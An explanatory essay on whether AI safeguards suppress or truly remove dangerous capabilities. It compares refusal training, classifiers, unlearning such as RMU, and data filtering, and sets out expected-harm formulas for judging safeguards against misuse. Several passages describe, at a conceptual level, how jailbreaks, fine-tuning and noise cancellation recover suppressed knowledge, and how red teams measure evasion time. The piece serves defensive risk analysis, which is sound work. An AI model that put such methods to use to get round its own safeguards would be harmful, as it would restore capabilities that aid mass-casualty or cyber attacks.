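# Suppressing or Removing a Dangerous AI Capability: How Threat Models Decide Which Is Needed

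## What it means to suppress or to remove a capability

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers build it in two stages. In pretraining, they feed a very large collection of books, websites, scientific papers and computer code through a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. An algorithm changes the weights slightly so that the network gives a higher probability to the fragment of text that comes next. In fine-tuning, developers train the network further on far less data so that it answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. Most of the model's knowledge comes from pretraining.

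A model can acquire a dangerous capability without anyone intending it. Papers on how viruses become more virulent are in the same archives as other biology papers, and a model that learns to predict them well absorbs some of their content. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests for such content with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge useful in biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Specialists removed the questions they judged sensitive, so the set is safe to publish but measures dangerous knowledge only indirectly. In the paper's first draft, Zephyr-7B, a small chat model that anyone can download, answered 65.5% of the biology questions correctly and OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 81.6%, where guessing gives 25%. Part of these scores may reflect memorised facts, because many of the biology questions came from open-access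 papers that the models had probably seen in training. A multiple-choice test also cannot show whether a model would be of practical help to someone planning an attack.

A capability here means something a model can do when someone makes a competent attempt to elicit it, whether or not the model does it by default. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may therefore have the same capability as one that answers them all.

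### Four places to intervene

In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples in which it declines harmful requests. This changes the weights, but it mainly affects which of the available answers the model gives. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the result as an appearance of forgetting, in which the model refuses to share the knowledge but still has it. A jailbreak, an input that makes the model give help it was trained to refuse, draws out that knowledge without changing the weights.

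Classifiers are part of the system around the main model. An input classifier is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that reads the user's request and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. An output classifier does the same with the answer. If the estimate is high, the system blocks the exchange. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety strategy, lists other possible responses, such as handing the conversation to a weaker model. Classifiers don't change the main model, so a person who runs it on their own machine can leave them out.

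Unlearning is training that a developer applies to a finished model to make it lose chosen knowledge while it keeps the rest. The method that Li and colleagues published along with their benchmark, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), is the best-known example. A network processes text in a stack of layers, and the numbers it computes at each layer are its activations. RMU picks one layer and trains the model on two bodies of text, one hazardous and one harmless. Write h for the activations of the model in training, h₀ for those of the original model, f for a hazardous passage and r for a harmless one. The training then makes this sum, averaged over many passages, as small as it can:

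‖h(f) − c·u‖² + α·‖h(r) − h₀(r)‖²

Here u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far training pushes the activations along it, and α sets the weight on the harmless text. The first term scrambles the model's processing of hazardous text, while the second keeps its processing of everything else close to the original.

The first draft of the paper called the method CUT and used a direction meant to point from expert to novice instead of a random one. In that draft, Zephyr-7B's score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cyber questions, roughly the level of guessing. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The drop was much larger in neighbouring subjects, from 52.4% to 22.9% on the MMLU questions about virology and from 63% to 50% on those about computer security.

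Data filtering acts earliest. The developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Shah and colleagues point out that someone has to classify every piece of training data as harmless or harmful, which is expensive and produces some errors. Filtering is even more expensive for a model that already exists, because the developer would have to repeat pretraining, and *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) gives this as a reason for turning to unlearning. Filtering also doesn't control how the model behaves on the missing subject. As *DETER* (2026) notes, that behaviour emerges from whatever text remains. The remaining text may be enough to rebuild part of the capability. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) raises this worry about unlearning, where a model might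 recombine harmless knowledge of chemistry into the synthesis route it was supposed to have lost, but the worry applies equally to filtering.

### Recovery cost as the dividing line

All four measures can produce a model that gives no dangerous answers on an ordinary test, but they differ in how hard it is to get those answers back. Shah and colleagues consider a capability removed when restoring it would take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never developed it.

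One can write the standard as a ratio, the effort needed to restore a capability divided by the effort needed to create it. Suppose, with invented figures, that teaching the capability to a model that never had it takes 1,000 hours of computing. If 10 hours restore it in the treated model, the ratio is 0.01, and the developer has only suppressed the capability, because the model no longer shows it but can easily regain it. If recovery takes 950 hours, the developer has removed it for most purposes. If recovery takes 300 hours, the model has clearly lost something, but anyone who wants the capability still saves 700 hours by starting from this model. The standard sets no cutoff between suppression and removal, and it is hard to see how any cutoff could avoid being arbitrary. Removal is a matter of degree, so a claim of removal is incomplete unless it states how much effort recovery took and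 what kind of recovery attempt was used.

This standard has two complications. "Cost" combines computing, data and skill, which different people have in different amounts. The ratio also doesn't show absolute size, so if teaching the capability takes few resources, a model can meet the standard perfectly and still stop almost nobody.

Shah and colleagues use "capability suppression" for the whole family of such measures, with complete removal as the ideal. They add that partial progress is still useful, particularly for models that the developer keeps on its own machines. In the narrower sense, suppression means a measure that leaves the capability easy to recover. This sense distinguishes suppression from removal, and the two deserve different amounts of trust.

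Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue for a rival standard, under which "machine unlearning" would mean only likeness to a model retrained without the data that the developer wants forgotten. Training involves chance, so such retraining yields a distribution of possible models. Unlearning is exact if the treated model follows that same distribution, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions is within a set tolerance. Most of what researchers call unlearning does not attempt this. Yoon and colleagues sort it by intent into methods that lower the probability of certain outputs, scramble internal activations (as RMU does), overwrite facts, train the model to refuse, or add filters outside the model. In their view, WMDP measures the suppression of capabilities, because a lower score on its questions is not evidence that the model resembles one that never saw the data.

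This seems right as a matter of terminology, but likeness to a retrained model is the wrong test for someone worried about misuse, because an adversary cares about how hard the capability is to recover, not how the model was trained. A model retrained without F may still have the dangerous capability if other data taught it. And where the distance τ refers to outputs, it can be small even though the capability is easy to recover, since two models with matching outputs can differ in how fast they relearn.

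The retrained model is still useful as a control. Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests of unlearning put substantial new information into the model, and so re-teach what they are meant to recover. A tester could catch this by running the same procedure on a model that never had the capability, because that model would improve too. Google DeepMind's standard already includes this comparison, which is missing when a tester reports only that "the knowledge came back".

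### Why unlearning mostly suppresses

Unlearning aims at removal. According to *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), a good method should make it impossible for anyone to recover the lost information through fine-tuning, probing or any other strategy. The methods mostly fall short of this, partly for technical reasons. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that true removal often means changing all of a model's weights, which is hard to do at scale and may make the model less useful. Even then, it is difficult to guarantee that the data is permanently gone. Many methods therefore aim at suppression from the outset. The usual tests favor this because they check only outputs, so a model can get full marks while still retaining the information.

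RMU was one of the first methods that outsiders examined closely. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a research note from the summer of 2024, reported that the method works largely by adding heavy noise to the model's internal processing whenever a hazardous subject comes up. When the noise was cancelled, the model became coherent again and regained about 71% of the score it had lost on the biology questions and about 45% of the score it had lost on the cyber questions. The title slightly overstates the findings, since more than half of the loss on the cyber questions persisted, and the note attributes that part to a deeper change.

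Later work shows the same pattern and describes it more openly. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that cut the success rate of open-ended hazardous requests to one small model by 91.4%. The model's accuracy on WMDP's cyber questions barely changed, from 49.32% to 48.01%. The model still had the knowledge, and the paper interprets the method as steering it towards refusal. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) likewise describes capabilities as suppressed but not fully erased, and recommends its method only where nobody will fine-tune the model afterwards. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) argues more generally that how much of a capability a model shows at release is separate from how easily it can acquire that capability later, so reducing the first does not necessarily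 reduce the second.

Shah and colleagues say it is disputed whether any of the unlearning methods they review removes knowledge from the weights. They say the methods do produce some suppression in practice, which could help when the developer controls access to the weights.

### The threat model behind the method

That last condition is an assumption about the adversary. A threat model is an explicit set of such assumptions: who might cause harm, what they want, what they can access and what resources they have. Two settings show how much depends on the threat model.

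In the simpler setting, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, and users can only exchange text with the model through an interface. To get dangerous help, they have to find an input that works despite any classifiers and monitoring the developer runs, and the developer can close their accounts or fix the weakness. In the other setting, the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it. Users can then run it without the developer's classifiers or monitoring and fine-tune it for as long as they can afford to, and the developer cannot recall it.

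Li and colleagues considered both settings in 2024 but designed their method for the first. They argued that unlearning backs up refusal, because a user who jailbreaks a served model gets nothing useful if the model has unlearned the dangerous material. They tested this with an automated search for jailbreaks against Yi-34B, a larger downloadable model. The search jailbroke the original model in fewer than 50 steps, whereas the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours on a high-end processor. The result is striking, but it rests on one question from biology and one from cybersecurity.

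The paper covers the open-weight setting in a separate appendix. After unlearning, fine-tuning Mistral-7B, another small model, on text about computing restored its performance on the cyber questions. The paper states that the method does not prevent relearning in models whose weights are public. It also lists cleaning models before release among the benefits of unlearning, but that benefit can only apply to people who would have come across the knowledge by accident.

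One of the WMDP paper's authors replied in the comments to the research note on RMU's shallowness, saying the paper had mostly considered a company that lets customers fine-tune its model through an interface. In that case, the company can apply unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and before the customer uses the result. The note's lead author accepted that the threat model mattered and that the paper had been explicit about it. In the same reply, the WMDP author also questioned whether RMU should still be called unlearning or was closer to a robust kind of refusal.

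Researchers now use RMU mainly as a baseline for newer methods, but the defence has held up better than the method. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that its own technique does not resist full fine-tuning either, but shows that a developer can preserve the effect by re-applying the same change to the weights after a customer's fine-tuning. This may be all the protection a company needs if it never releases the weights, but it offers very little against a determined user who can download the model.

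Both sides of the 2024 exchange accepted that the knowledge was recoverable. They had to settle whether the people who might want it would ever be in a position to recover it. We cannot determine that by measuring the model, because it depends on how bad the harm would be, who would try to cause it, how much of the system they could reach, and what help they could find elsewhere. For which harms and against which adversaries is suppression enough?

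## How harm, adversary and safeguard combine in one calculation

A developer can judge whether safeguards are enough for a particular model by estimating how much harm the model would add with them in place, and comparing that estimate with the most harm it is willing to accept. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an estimate for an imagined developer that keeps the model's weights private and offers an AI assistant through an interface. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level in a stated setting. In this example, the level is a threshold T of expected harm per year, which the developer could measure in deaths or money.

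The adversary is a novice, which the paper defines as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice puts more than two weeks into trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular route. These definitions exclude many people, including trained scientists and anyone backed by a government. The developer therefore has to use tests of the model's capabilities to show separately that the model adds no serious risk by helping them.

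### From time spent to expected harm

The calculation starts with a curve, p(t), which gives a novice's chance of success after t days of work. Experts on the threat estimate this curve for a world without the assistant, p_none(t). They then use tests of the model's capabilities to estimate it for a version of the assistant that answers every request, p_pre(t). They also estimate how long novices are willing to keep trying, as a distribution f(t), along with the number of attempts a year, a, and the average damage from a successful one, D. The risk without the assistant is then

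R_none = a · D · ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over all lengths of effort, weighting each length by the share of novices who would go on for that long. (The printed equation has p_pre where the definitions call for p_none, which must be a slip.) The risk with the safeguarded assistant, R_post, has the same form but uses a third curve, p_post(t). The developer compares the difference R_post − R_none with T.

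To get the third curve, the developer measures how much time the safeguards cost an attacker. Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the route to harm, and a red team, people whom the developer pays to evade the safeguards, tries to get them answered. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unrestricted assistant would give. Banning red-teamers' accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A separate team finds out how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new one. The result is E(r), the total time a person spends on evasion to get r requests answered. If a novice with the unrestricted assistant makes Q requests a day, then

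p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The safeguards delay a novice but don't change how much the answers help. As an invented example, suppose a novice makes four requests a day and 120 answers give a 5% chance of success. Getting those answers takes 30 days with the unrestricted assistant. If evading the safeguards adds 45 days, the novice needs 75 days to reach 5%, and a novice who gives up after 30 days never reaches it. The table extends this example to three groups of novices.

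| Gives up after | Share of novices | Chance with no assistant | Chance with unrestricted assistant | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0.1% | 5% | 1% |
| 75 days | 30% | 0.5% | 10% | 5% |
| 150 days | 10% | 1% | 15% | 8% |
| Average | | 0.31% | 7.5% | 2.9% |

The unrestricted assistant adds 7.19 percentage points to the average chance of success and the safeguarded one adds 2.59, so about 36% of the added risk remains with the safeguards. Most of that remaining risk comes from the more patient novices.

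If safeguards take long enough to evade, p_post(t) falls below p_none(t), and the equation seems to imply that the assistant makes the world safer by wasting attackers' time. But a novice who was getting nowhere would presumably stop using the assistant and go back to other sources, so a developer applying the model should use whichever curve is higher.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They concede that some are false, but think a developer can make each one conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. Among other things, they assume that the number of attempts a year is fixed and that attempts are independent. They also assume that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, and that a novice benefits from only a limited number of answers a day.

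### Acting before the risk crosses the threshold

An estimate made before release goes out of date, because far more people can look for jailbreaks afterwards and some will share what they find. The imagined developer therefore follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T. It keeps the red team working after release and lets its members search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice could. If the estimated risk is heading above T, it repairs the safeguards or restricts access to the assistant within a month.

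The month is an arbitrary placeholder for the time a developer needs to respond. To check whether it is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which novices start attempts at random times and then, on a chosen day, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working completely. Novices who are partway through an attempt continue from where they are, but at the faster pace the unrestricted assistant allows. With the paper's example settings, the risk took three months to pass T, so a developer that responds in one month stays below it. This margin exists only because the attempts are slow. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle harms that someone could cause within days, using a handful of answers.

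The finished safety case makes three main claims: that the assistant adds no serious risk by any other route, that the risk stays below T with the safeguards and policies in place, and that the safeguards stay in place. The support for the second claim is weaker than it looks from the equations, because the evidence that the inputs are conservative is mostly expert judgement. The third claim assumes that nobody outside the company is likely to be both able and motivated to remove the safeguards. That assumption is plainly false for an open-weight model, but the equations still apply. When evasion takes almost no time, E(r) is close to zero and the safeguarded curve matches the unrestricted one.

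Safeguards are also only one way to keep the total below T. The British government's AI Security Institute, whose staff co-wrote the paper, gives two alternatives in its summary, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. One is to show that the model is too weak to matter even without safeguards. The other is to make society harder to harm, for instance by protecting critical infrastructure against cyber-attacks.

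### A simpler form

Few developers will have good estimates of all these curves. The following simplification, which is this reference's own, replaces them with four numbers:

Added harm a year = N × b × Δp × H

N is the number of attempts a year. The bypass share, b, is the share of would-be attackers who get past the safeguard and obtain the full capability. The uplift, Δp, is how much that capability raises an attacker's chance of success, and H is the harm from one success. Clymer and colleagues write N as a and H as D, and Δp is the average gap between p_pre and p_none. Their model gives the same answer as this one if b stands for the fraction of the unrestricted assistant's added risk that remains after the safeguards, which was 36% in the novice example.

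A safeguard is good enough if the added harm is no more than T, which means that

b ≤ T / (N × Δp × H)

The terms on the right-hand side describe the world and the capability, while b describes the safeguard in the setting where people encounter it. Later sections cover how to set T and H, the evidence on b for suppressed and removed capabilities, and how much Δp shrinks when attackers have other sources of help.

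Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 200 attempts a year, the full capability raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.0009 (from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000), each success kills 10,000 people, and the developer will accept 100 expected deaths a year. Without any safeguard, the model would add 200 × 0.0009 = 0.18 successful attacks a year (about one every five and a half years), or 1,800 expected deaths a year. The limit on b is therefore 100/1,800, or about 5.6%. The table shows the expected deaths a year for three safeguards, and how they change when H is a hundred times smaller or larger.

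| Safeguard | b | H = 100 | H = 10,000 | H = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 18 | 1,800 | 180,000 |
| Suppression, downloadable weights | 90% | 16.2 | 1,620 | 162,000 |
| Removal, downloadable weights | 5% | 0.9 | 90 | 9,000 |
| Suppression behind an interface | 2% | 0.36 | 36 | 3,600 |
| Limit on b for T = 100 | | no limit | 5.6% | 0.056% |

In the middle column, suppression meets the developer's threshold when the model is behind an interface, but misses it by a wide margin once people can download the weights. Removal narrowly meets the threshold. At a million deaths per success, all three cases fail to meet it, and at a hundred deaths the developer needs no safeguard to meet it.

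These figures are averages over many years. For a model behind the interface, 36 expected deaths a year means roughly one attack in 280 years that kills 10,000 people, with no attack in nearly every year. A developer could therefore be badly wrong about b for a long time without seeing it in the death toll.

The terms are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too. If N, Δp and H are each three times too low, the true limit is 27 times lower than the calculated one, or about 0.2% instead of 5.6%. If they are each three times too high, the limit is about 150%, and no safeguard is necessary. The distance from the limit is therefore more informative than a pass or fail. Removal, at 5%, is so close to the limit that a 12% error in any one term can change the result, whereas suppression on downloadable weights is 16 times the limit.

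### The same calculation with published figures

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) makes a very similar calculation for cyber-attacks. It divides attacks into ten types, multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success for each type, and adds up the results. It then multiplies the total by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public interface, 2 for open weights, between 0.45 and 0.60 for an interface with safety filters, and between 0.001 and 0.09 for access limited to vetted customers.

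Their reference model is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 and which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten tries. They estimate that a model at that level behind a public interface would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. To get below a benchmark of $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what the public interface gives, a figure that comes from the same division as the limit on b. Under their assumptions, ordinary safety filters fall far short of this. But those assumptions, including every exposure factor, are their own guesses, and they offer the 1.5% as a target for auditors to test companies against.

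The headline figure is also a weaker measure of the dangerous capability than it seems, because about 73% of it comes from phishing, business email fraud and other common crime. For a model that never completed the simulated network attack, the same method still gives about $49.9 billion, nearly fifty times the benchmark. Almost any useful model would exceed a threshold set for all cybercrime combined, and such a threshold doesn't show whether a developer should suppress or remove one particular skill. To decide that, the developer has to apply the formula to one route to harm at a time, with a T set for that route. Anterola and colleagues seem to recognise the problem, since they base their proposed trigger for stronger safeguards on the first complete runs of the simulated attack rather than on the dollar figures.

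Their total also counts only what attackers gain from AI, not what defenders gain. If better defences cancelled 75% of the harm from common crime, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. The simplified formula has the same gap unless the estimates of Δp and H allow for better defences.

### When the number of attempts is not fixed

Clymer and colleagues hold the number of attempts constant and let the model change the chance of success. Anterola and colleagues put most of the effect in the other term. In their central estimate the model draws in additional attempts, between 2% and 20% more depending on the type of attack, and an existing criminal who merely succeeds more often adds nothing to the total. A full account needs both effects. If a model raises the number of attempts from N₀ to N₁ and the chance of success from p₀ to p₁, the added harm without a safeguard is

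H × (N₁p₁ − N₀p₀) = H × (N₀Δp + (N₁ − N₀)p₁)

The simplified formula includes only the first part. The second can be large because a newcomer's whole chance of success counts, not just the uplift. In the invented example, suppose another 100 people would try only if they could get the capability. With p₁ at 0.001, they add 1,000 expected deaths to the 1,800, and the limit on b falls from 5.6% to about 3.6%. Suppression behind the interface still passes, with 56 expected deaths, but removal now fails, with 140.

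Some evidence suggests that AI raises the number of attacks, but it comes from estimates rather than counts of actual attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyber-attacks with separate terms for the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. Attack volume generally rose with AI capability, especially for phishing and data breaches. No single term explained most of the added risk across the nine models. Nine human experts supplied the estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, and a language model simulating experts supplied the rest. When the language model also estimated the ransomware scenario, its figures for quantities were often lower than the human experts', by up to 70%, so the other eight models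 may understate the growth in volume. The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

N and H are even harder to estimate for biological attacks. Anterola and colleagues decline to give values for either, because sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that there are no outcomes to check an estimate against. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) tries to fill the gap with historical cases, expert judgement and forecasts based on comparable events. An N of 200 for biological attacks is an assumption, so a developer should try several values.

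Automation could also make N depend on computing power rather than on the number of people who want to do harm, because one person could direct a system that runs attacks by itself at machine speed. Anterola and colleagues point this out for cyber-attacks and say their estimates are too low in that respect.

### Partial help and unequal attackers

The formula treats a bypass as all or nothing, but a safeguard can fail partially. Suppose that 2% of attackers get the full capability and another 20% get enough help for a fifth of the uplift. The effective bypass share is then 2% + (20% × 0.2) = 6%, and suppression behind the interface fails, with 108 expected deaths. Removal can also fail partially, because attackers may be able to use what is left even if the full capability is hard to restore. If 5% of attackers restore it and the treated model still gives the other 95% a tenth of the uplift,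 the effective share is 5% + (95% × 0.1) = 14.5%, or 261 expected deaths.

A fifth of the uplift is hard to interpret in practice. Many attacks succeed only if every step in a series succeeds, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. If full help triples the chance at each of two steps, the whole attack becomes nine times as likely. Help with only one of them makes it three times as likely, so half the help gives a quarter of the full increase. But when an attacker is stuck on just one step, a single answer may supply the entire uplift. The share of requests that a red team gets answered is therefore a poor guide to b unless the developer knows which requests matter most.

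Attackers who get past a safeguard are unlikely to be a random sample of those who try. Suppose that ten of the 200 attempts in the earlier example come from skilled attackers, who account for half of the total uplift. If 21% of the skilled attempts and 1% of the other 190 get past the safeguard, the average bypass share is still 2%, and the simple formula gives 36 expected deaths. Calculating each group separately gives 189 expected deaths from the skilled attackers and 9 from the rest, or 198 in total. The exposure factors for vetted access follow the same pattern and are ninety times as high for the most capable class of attacker as for the least capable. A developer can account for these differences by calculating the added harm for each kind of attacker and summing the results, and probably should whenever skill affects both the ability to get past the safeguard and what an attacker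 gains by it.

### One bypass, many attackers

The assumption that attackers act independently is the hardest to defend, because someone who finds a bypass can publish it. The formula can still work without independence, because expected harm depends on the average of b over time, whether attackers get through one by one or all at once. The error comes from using a value of b that a red team measured before release, when nobody had yet published a bypass.

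Suppose that b is normally 2%, that a universal jailbreak becomes public in half of all years, and that it raises b to 90% until the developer fixes it. If the fix takes a month, b averages about 5.7% and expected deaths rise from 36 to 102, just over the threshold. If the fix takes a week, they rise only to about 51. In this example, the developer's response time matters as much as the safeguard's initial strength.

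This may overstate the danger from slow attacks, since a month of open access covers only part of an attempt that takes many months. Clymer and colleagues included a three-month delay in their simulation for that reason. But the delay depends on their assumption that novices gain nothing from asking more than a few questions a day. That seems doubtful when the help consists of written answers, because a person can save many of them in an afternoon and use them long after the developer has fixed the fault. Clymer and colleagues also assume that a published jailbreak doesn't prompt anyone new to try. If it does, N and b rise together, and multiplying their separate averages gives too low a figure.

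Developers cannot fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so a published bypass keeps working on them. Removal has a similar weakness, because even if restoring the capability is far too expensive for nearly all attackers, only one person has to do it and upload the restored model. If there is a 10% chance each year that someone does so, at a random time, and b then rises permanently from 5% to 90%, the expected deaths are about 167 in the first year and 312 in the second. For an open-weight model, the relevant recovery cost is therefore the cost to the most capable person willing to share the result.

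### Which verdicts hold up

Most of these corrections increase the added harm, so they are more likely to turn a pass into a failure than the reverse. In the invented example, suppression on downloadable weights would still fail unless the product of N, Δp and H were about sixteen times smaller than assumed. The verdict that a harm of 100 deaths needs no safeguard is also fairly secure. With no safeguard, b is already 100%, so leaks and published bypasses cannot increase the expected deaths, which would have to rise more than fivefold from 18 to reach the threshold. Automated attacks are the most likely way for that to happen.

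Removal passes narrowly at 5%, but any one of the corrections makes it fail. Suppression behind an interface still passes with the additional attempts, but it fails if the safeguard leaks, if skilled attackers get through more often, or if a public jailbreak goes unfixed for a month. The unfixed jailbreak puts it only two deaths over the limit, while the skilled attackers multiply its expected deaths by five and a half. A developer relying on suppression would need a measured b several times below the limit and a way to fix a public jailbreak within days.

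If T stays the same, a harm a hundred times worse reduces the tolerable bypass share to a hundredth, whatever the values of N and Δp.

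## How the severity of the harm sets the failure rate that can be tolerated

The calculation so far treats the severity of a harm as one number, H. Because an attack can have several outcomes, H has to be their average, weighted by probability. In an invented example, a released pathogen kills 100 people in 99 cases out of 100, and in the remaining case it spreads and kills a million. The average is 10,099 deaths, and about 99% of it comes from the rare case. A developer that planned for the typical outcome would set the tolerable bypass share about a hundred times too high.

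Severity is one reason to treat contagious agents separately from poisons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, prioritizes testing biological capabilities over chemical ones because their potential harm is more severe. Severity also depends on whether anyone can contain or repair the damage. OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if people would feel the harm immediately or could not feasibly remedy it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) accepts somewhat weaker protection for models that could help with major cyber-attacks, partly because defenders could automate their own work and society could adapt after a leak.

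The same safeguard can be good enough for fraud and far too weak for a pandemic because the two harms differ in size and reversibility. Suppose a safeguard fails one time in fifty, so b is 2%. Fraudsters make 100,000 attempts a year, the capability adds one percentage point to each attempt's chance of success, and each victim loses $5,000. The safeguard cuts the added frauds from 1,000 a year to 20, which cost $100,000 in total. Banks can refund the victims, and the developer can study the 20 cases and improve the safeguard.

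For a pandemic that kills a million people, the earlier figures of 200 attempts and an uplift of 0.0009 give 0.0036 added pandemics a year with the same safeguard. That means a 3.5% chance of at least one added pandemic over ten years, and 3,600 expected deaths a year. Nobody can undo those deaths, and the developer would have no failure to study until a pandemic had already happened.

### Tolerable frequencies in other industries

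Regulators of chemical plants and nuclear power stations also have to decide how often a rare disaster may happen. Engineers estimate how often a site will have an accident that kills at least a given number of people, and plot that frequency against the number of deaths as a frequency-consequence curve. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* explains that two lines commonly divide the chart into three regions. Risks above the upper line are intolerable, and risks below the lower line are broadly acceptable. The operator has to reduce risks between the two lines as far as is reasonably practicable.

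*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), classes the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year. HSE later estimated the risks around Britain's major chemical sites and found that about 50 of some 1,400 exceeded this limit.

The criterion is less binding than its precision suggests. Burnup and Smith, two safety consultants, note that the 2001 document sets clear boundaries for the risk to an individual but only gives guidance on the risk to groups. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards, describes a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risks, though companies should make the cheaper improvements voluntarily.

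The limit also applies to each site separately. If all 1,400 sites were exactly at the limit, Britain could expect such an accident about every three and a half years. A threshold for AI has the same ambiguity, because a risk that seems tolerable from one model may not be tolerable if twenty models each pose it.

HSE's criterion is a single point, so anyone who wants to apply it to worse accidents has to choose how fast the tolerable frequency falls. Let F be the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill at least H people. Then

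F = (1/5,000) × (50/H)^α

The tolerable frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths if α is 1, and to the square of that number if α is 2. The table shows both versions, though HSE proposes neither for AI.

| Deaths, at least | Yearly limit, α = 1 | Yearly limit, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 200 million |
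| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |

The case for α = 1 is that it gives every death the same weight. On that line, accidents killing 100 to 1,000 people contribute as many expected deaths as those killing 1,000 to 10,000. A steeper line can lead to more deaths, because a regulator with a fixed budget may spend it on preventing one rare disaster and neglect common accidents that kill more people in total.

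Supporters of a steeper line think a disaster is worse than the same number of deaths in separate accidents. TÜV Rheinland notes that a steep slope builds in this aversion to disasters and favours designs with less potential for large accidents. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that similarly says judgements about whether a safety measure costs too much should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". The guidance doesn't specify a slope, and TÜV Rheinland reports that regulators' criteria vary widely.

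Part of this dispute is about what H includes. A pandemic can overwhelm hospitals and bring down governments, so its death toll understates the damage. But a developer can add that damage to H directly, and also using a steeper line would then count it twice. For AI misuse, a proportional rule with a full estimate of H seems easier to defend. The remaining reason for a steeper line is that estimates for the worst events are the least reliable, which justifies a safety margin but not any particular exponent.

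Neither version is a natural standard at the scale of a pandemic. At least four pandemics since 1918 have each killed a million people or more, so a limit of one in 100 million a year is far below the risk people already live with. This gap shows how far the table extends a rule written for industrial sites, though it doesn't make it acceptable for a company to add to the risk.

### Risk thresholds for AI

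Changing the standard greatly reduces how often the safeguard can be allowed to fail. In the earlier example, an unprotected model adds 0.18 successful attacks a year, each killing 10,000 people. Under the invented threshold of 100 expected deaths a year, one such attack a century is tolerable, so the bypass share b can be as high as 5.6%. Under HSE's criterion, extended in proportion, only one in a million years is tolerable, so b can be at most 0.000001/0.18, or about one in 180,000.

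In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung looked at how AI companies could borrow from these industries. A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk, such as how far a model may raise the chance of a certain amount of damage. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the developer considers a model too dangerous without further safeguards. Companies did not seem to use risk thresholds at the time. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommend that companies use them to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

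Later proposals apply the idea to particular harms. Anterola and colleagues' benchmark of $1 billion a year for cyber-attacks is a risk threshold. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, 2026) proposes a framework for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The main objection is that nobody can estimate the inputs. Nuclear regulation met the same objection, and HSE acknowledged that many experts considered the risks too uncertain to quantify, but held that the public should still have an accurate account of them. The objection is stronger for AI misuse, because attackers change their behaviour to defeat a safety system. Pumps and valves don't, and engineers have records of their failures. Anterola and colleagues declined to give values for the number of biological attacks or the harm from each.

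Capability thresholds don't remove this problem, because a developer still has to decide which capability is too dangerous. That decision implies guesses about how many people would misuse the capability, how much it would help them and how much harm they would do. An explicit risk threshold at least lets outsiders see and dispute those guesses.

### The classes that developers use

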